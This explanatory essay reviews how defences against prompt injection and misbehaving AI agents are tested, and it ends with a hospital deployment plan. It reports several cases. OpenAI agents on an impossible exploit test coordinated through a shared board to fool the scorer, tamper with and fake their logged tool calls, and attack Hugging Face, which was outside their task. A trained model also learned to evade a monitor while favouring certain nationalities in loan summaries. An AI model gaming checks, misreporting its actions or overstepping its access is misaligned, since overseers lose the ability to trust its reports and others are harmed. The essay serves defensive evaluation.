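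The format of a text also affects how often detectors flag it. The best detector flagged 72% of harmless prompts from that set when they were wrapped in JSON, a format that software tools often use for their results, compared with 38% of the whole set without the wrapping. Hospital records rarely discuss security, so the detector should flag a smaller share of them, but a hospital should still test it on records in the format its agents receive.

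Downloadable detectors vary widely in how well they work on specialised text. ProtectAI-v2 had an F1 score of 90% on the general test and 91% on the four specialised fields combined. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 fell from 54% to 19%, which implies that it caught at most about a fifth of the specialised injections.

To reduce false alarms, the researchers wrote 419 harmless examples that resemble attacks and added them to the training data. The best detector's false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions. A developer who tested only on prompts written in-house would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Training on harmless examples from the same source as the real traffic might work better, and a hospital has plenty of these in its own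 logs, but the researchers did not try it.

### A new kind of system

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied G-Safeguard and BlindGuard to a film recommender where each user and each film has its own agent. A user agent rates or ranks films, and then the user and film agents update their memories. In the main tests, a quarter of each type of agent were attackers trying to spread an obscure idea, such as a little-known genre. To decide whether the idea had reached an honest agent, a language model compared that agent's memory with its original state.

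Hu and colleagues had to change both defences to use them in a recommender. They rebuilt G-Safeguard's graph for two groups of agents with different jobs, staged new attacks and trained the detector on them. They also replaced the part of BlindGuard that describes each agent. Their results therefore show how well the two designs work after rebuilding and retraining, but not whether a detector trained on quiz discussions would recognise attacks in a recommender.

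G-Safeguard reduced the spread among user agents in every configuration. It gave film agents almost no protection when each user considered one film at a time, or when there were two films for every user. BlindGuard moderately reduced the spread among user agents in most configurations, but it helped film agents little unless there were only 50 films for 100 users. Hu and colleagues suggest that BlindGuard performs poorly because some films have many more contacts than others. That explanation needs testing, because the mathematical model they use assumes that agents of the same kind have roughly equal numbers of contacts.

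The size of the protection is uncertain. Hu and colleagues did not check whether the differences would persist over repeated runs, and they independently checked only some of the language model's judgements. They also did not measure whether the recommendations were still good with a defence in place. This matters because a defence can always limit the spread of an idea by isolating so many agents that the system stops being useful.

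Still, the gap between users and films shows that an average over all the agents can hide differences between roles. An operator who stages attacks in a new system should report the results separately for each role.

### Work without an answer key

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the weakness. Agents meant to work alone found a shared message board, where they looked together for ways to fool the automatic scorer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board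 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked mainly from the more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also used a classifier to sort the messages by purpose, but it distinguished attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs so poorly that they merged the two categories.

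The figure of 700 is therefore an estimate based largely on machine labels. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The labels "attack agent", "infected" and "normal" fit these agents badly, because an attack agent is one that an adversary controls and there was no adversary here. The agent that started the board was asking for help with an impossible task. The main organiser, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, arrived about ten hours later. During its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on, so if giving out such work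 makes an agent an attacker, many of them were attackers too.

"Infected" describes the recruits somewhat better, since other agents' messages drew them in. But INFA-Guard's definition requires an agent to start with the right answer, and an impossible task has no right answer. Many agents were also looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so the messages may have shown them how to cheat rather than made them want to.

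"Normal" depends on what an agent was allowed to do. The agents were assigned to break into the target program, but not into Hugging Face. OpenAI meant most of its agents to stay isolated, but in some runs it let them delegate work to one another, so the same message could be routine in one run and a violation in another. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. A reader on the forum LessWrong noted, in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, that one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. A detector like BlindGuard, which looks for agents unlike the majority, might have flagged that agent before any of the 700.

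Labelling actions would be more practical than labelling agents. A reviewer could ask whether an agent used a forbidden channel, contacted a system outside its task, gave work to another agent without permission or altered a record of its actions. The reviewer can answer most of these questions from the agent's permissions, without an answer key, and can give one agent several labels.

Labels of this kind still require accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked tool calls, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the examples were small, but a reviewer who trusted those transcripts would have labelled the wrong action. Operators should therefore have the tools record each call in a log that the agents cannot change.

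### Misconduct that behaviour cannot confirm

The agents tampered with their records because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. METR could tell this from the agents' written reasoning. Without that reasoning, an investigator would have found it much harder to distinguish deception from a fault in the logs.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers who label an example "deceptive" are therefore, they argue, making a claim about what the model believes and wants, which its behaviour may not reveal.

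One difficulty is telling a deliberate strategy from a learned habit. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a way of writing that earned rewards. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether the summaries change.

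Models also play roles. In a test called MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may not have been deceiving anyone, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience.

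In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They conclude that Gemini may have been sincere. If so, labelling its answer as a lie would be a mistake.

They consider five ways around these problems:

- Researchers could look for any statement that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but the researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
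- They could take the labels from the model's written reasoning. This works fairly well for current models, but it labels all unstated deception as honest, and future models may be able to deceive without writing down their plans.
- They could train a false belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief. Checking whether the training worked is as hard as finding out what any other model believes.
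- They could study agents doing realistic work, whose actions may contradict their words. Smith and colleagues like this approach, but realistic settings allow more innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
- They could train a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic deception. It might, but nobody can check without examples of strategic deception.

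The Hugging Face incident, eight months later, weakens the objection to realistic settings. Agents took real actions to mislead a scorer and stated that purpose in their written reasoning. This looks much more like strategic deception than the scene in MASK does. But the labels would still come from written reasoning, so a detector that did well on these transcripts might fail on an agent that didn't write down its purpose.

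Many operators can manage without a label for intent. If a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, a doctor can mark it as dangerous without knowing why the agent left it out. Smith and colleagues accept that developers can deal with much non-strategic deception by measuring behaviour and adjusting the training. That approach fails if a model behaves well only when it expects somebody to check, because its behaviour in the checked cases would be better than in the rest.

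### A hospital with no known attacks

Suppose a hospital has one agent that summarises patients' records and another that uses the summaries to book treatment. The hospital has six months of private logs, about 90,000 runs at 500 a day, and knows of no attack. An attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter, or add a false statement, for example that the patient has already had a scan.

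The available defences need very different things from the hospital:

| Defence | Data needed | What the hospital could claim before launch | What staff should review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions like CaMeL's | Tool descriptions and access rules | Text in a record cannot add an action to the plan, if the software works as designed | Blocked actions, failed tasks and changes to the rules |
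| Reviewer model with a written policy | The policy, and staged violations for testing | The share of staged violations it stops, and the share of normal runs it interrupts | Cases where staff disagree with the reviewer |
| Released prompt-injection detector | Normal records for the threshold, and planted injections for testing | The false-alarm rate on the hospital's own records, and recall on the planted injections | Flagged documents and a random sample of the others |
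| Detector trained on normal runs, like SAIGuard's | Months of logs with few or no attacks in them | The false-alarm rate on a later month | Flagged runs, especially after a change of model or tool |
| G-Safeguard | Staged attacks in a copy of the system | Recall on techniques kept out of training, for each agent | Flags for each agent |
| INFA-Guard | Staged attacks, and a judgement of whether each reply was misled | The same, plus how often its rewriting introduces errors | Every rewritten reply |

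The hospital should start with the restrictions, because its staff can list many harmful actions without having seen an attack. For example, it could limit the booking agent to the patient whose record is open and to treatments that a doctor has ordered. The software would take the treatment from the signed order, which an attacker cannot change by editing a letter. Some legitimate tasks will fail, as they did in the tests of CaMeL, so the hospital should replay a few hundred logged tasks to find out how many.

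These rules would not stop the false statement about the scan, because an agent that believes it and doesn't book a scan has taken no forbidden action. But the imaging department has its own records, and a simple program can check whether they include the scan. Allergies and current medicines usually have their own fields too. Together, these records form a partial answer key, which covers some of the most dangerous errors but can't show whether a summary gives the right impression of a complicated illness.

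BlindGuard is a poor choice for this hospital's two agents because they do different jobs, so there is no majority to compare either one with. A detector that compares each agent with its own past runs makes more sense. A graph of two agents gives G-Safeguard little information, though its design might suit a larger system. INFA-Guard's remedies are risky in any hospital because they would either let a language model rewrite medical text or replace the booking agent with a copy of the summarising agent. A safer response to an alarm is to pause the booking and ask a member of staff.

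#### Before launch

The hospital can choose a threshold based on how much time it has for reviews. If a nurse has an hour a day and each check takes five minutes, that allows 12 checks. A threshold at the 98th percentile of scores from earlier months would produce about ten alarms a day, leaving time to check two randomly chosen runs. The latest month, about 15,000 runs, should stay out of the training data so that the hospital can see whether the alarm rate holds.

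To estimate recall, staff can plant attacks in fictional patients' records and run the records through a copy of the system. They should run each record several times with the planted text and several times without it. If the scan is missing only from the bookings made with the planted text, the hospital can label the agents as infected without an answer key for the whole record. Several people should write the attacks so that the attacks don't all share one style.

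Suppose the detector catches 27 of 30 techniques that its developers did not use for training or tuning. The hospital could say that the detector flags about 2% of normal runs and caught 90% of the techniques tested. With so few techniques, the true figure for similar ones could be from about 74% to 98%. The hospital could not claim to stop 90% of real attacks, because nobody knows whether real attackers will use similar techniques. It also could not claim that its agents are free of deception.

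The detector could run for the first few weeks without being able to pause anything. Staff would still review its alarms, and a badly chosen threshold would waste their time but would not delay anyone's treatment.

#### After launch

For every run, the hospital should keep the agents' instructions, the version of the record they read, their messages, the tool calls as the tools recorded them, and the detector's score. It should also record the versions of the models and the detector, because changing any of them can shift the scores. Reviewers need an "unclear" option so that they don't have to label every run with an odd summary as either an attack or normal.

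If two random checks a day, or 730 a year, find no missed attacks, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% of unflagged runs, which could still be more than 700 missed attacks a year. Random checks are useful for finding common failures, such as summaries that leave out medicines, but they can't show that attacks are rare. The hospital can learn more about recall by continuing to plant attacks in records of fictional patients, particularly after each update.

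Once the hospital has confirmed a first attack, a language model could write variations on it for training, and staff could search the old logs for similar cases. If they find any in the training data that was assumed to be normal, the hospital should remove the affected runs and retrain the detector.

### Privacy limits on sharing logs

Hospitals could find rare attacks sooner by pooling their logs, but the logs contain medical records. In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share records once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier and has no knowledge that the remainder could identify a patient. The identifiers include names, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. The hospital can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The European Union's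 General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and it still applies after names are replaced with codes if the hospital can link the codes to patients.

Removing dates from logs is a particular problem for a booking agent. If an attack delays an urgent appointment by three months, a log that contains only the year will not show it. An expert might approve shifting all of one patient's dates by the same amount, which would keep the delay visible.

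Removing only names and official identifiers would leave a lot of private information behind. Hu and colleagues adapted an attack that extracts personal details from agents' memories. In the original study of that attack, details about times and places leaked most easily, while official identifiers hardly leaked.

If the hospital uses a reviewer model on another company's servers, every check sends patient information to that company. HIPAA generally requires a contract that binds the company to protect this information. A small detector on the hospital's own computers avoids the transfer, so it may be worth using even if it is somewhat less accurate.

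PIDS-Bench had a milder version of the sharing problem, because the licence for one of its sources forbids redistribution of the conversations. It replaces the text of each conversation with a fingerprint, a code calculated from the exact wording. Anyone with a licensed copy of the source can use the fingerprints to find the conversations. This would not help another hospital, which has no copy of the records. Fingerprints of short entries could also reveal their contents, since an outsider can calculate the codes for likely entries and look for a match.

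The hospital could instead bring outside investigators to the data. METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The hospital would need similar controls to protect its patients, but it should agree in advance that investigators may publish how many attacks they found and how many the defence missed.

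Staff can also re-create a confirmed attack in a letter about a fictional patient and share the new letter. Other hospitals could test their detectors on it and generate variations of it for training, although the copy may lack whatever made the original convincing.
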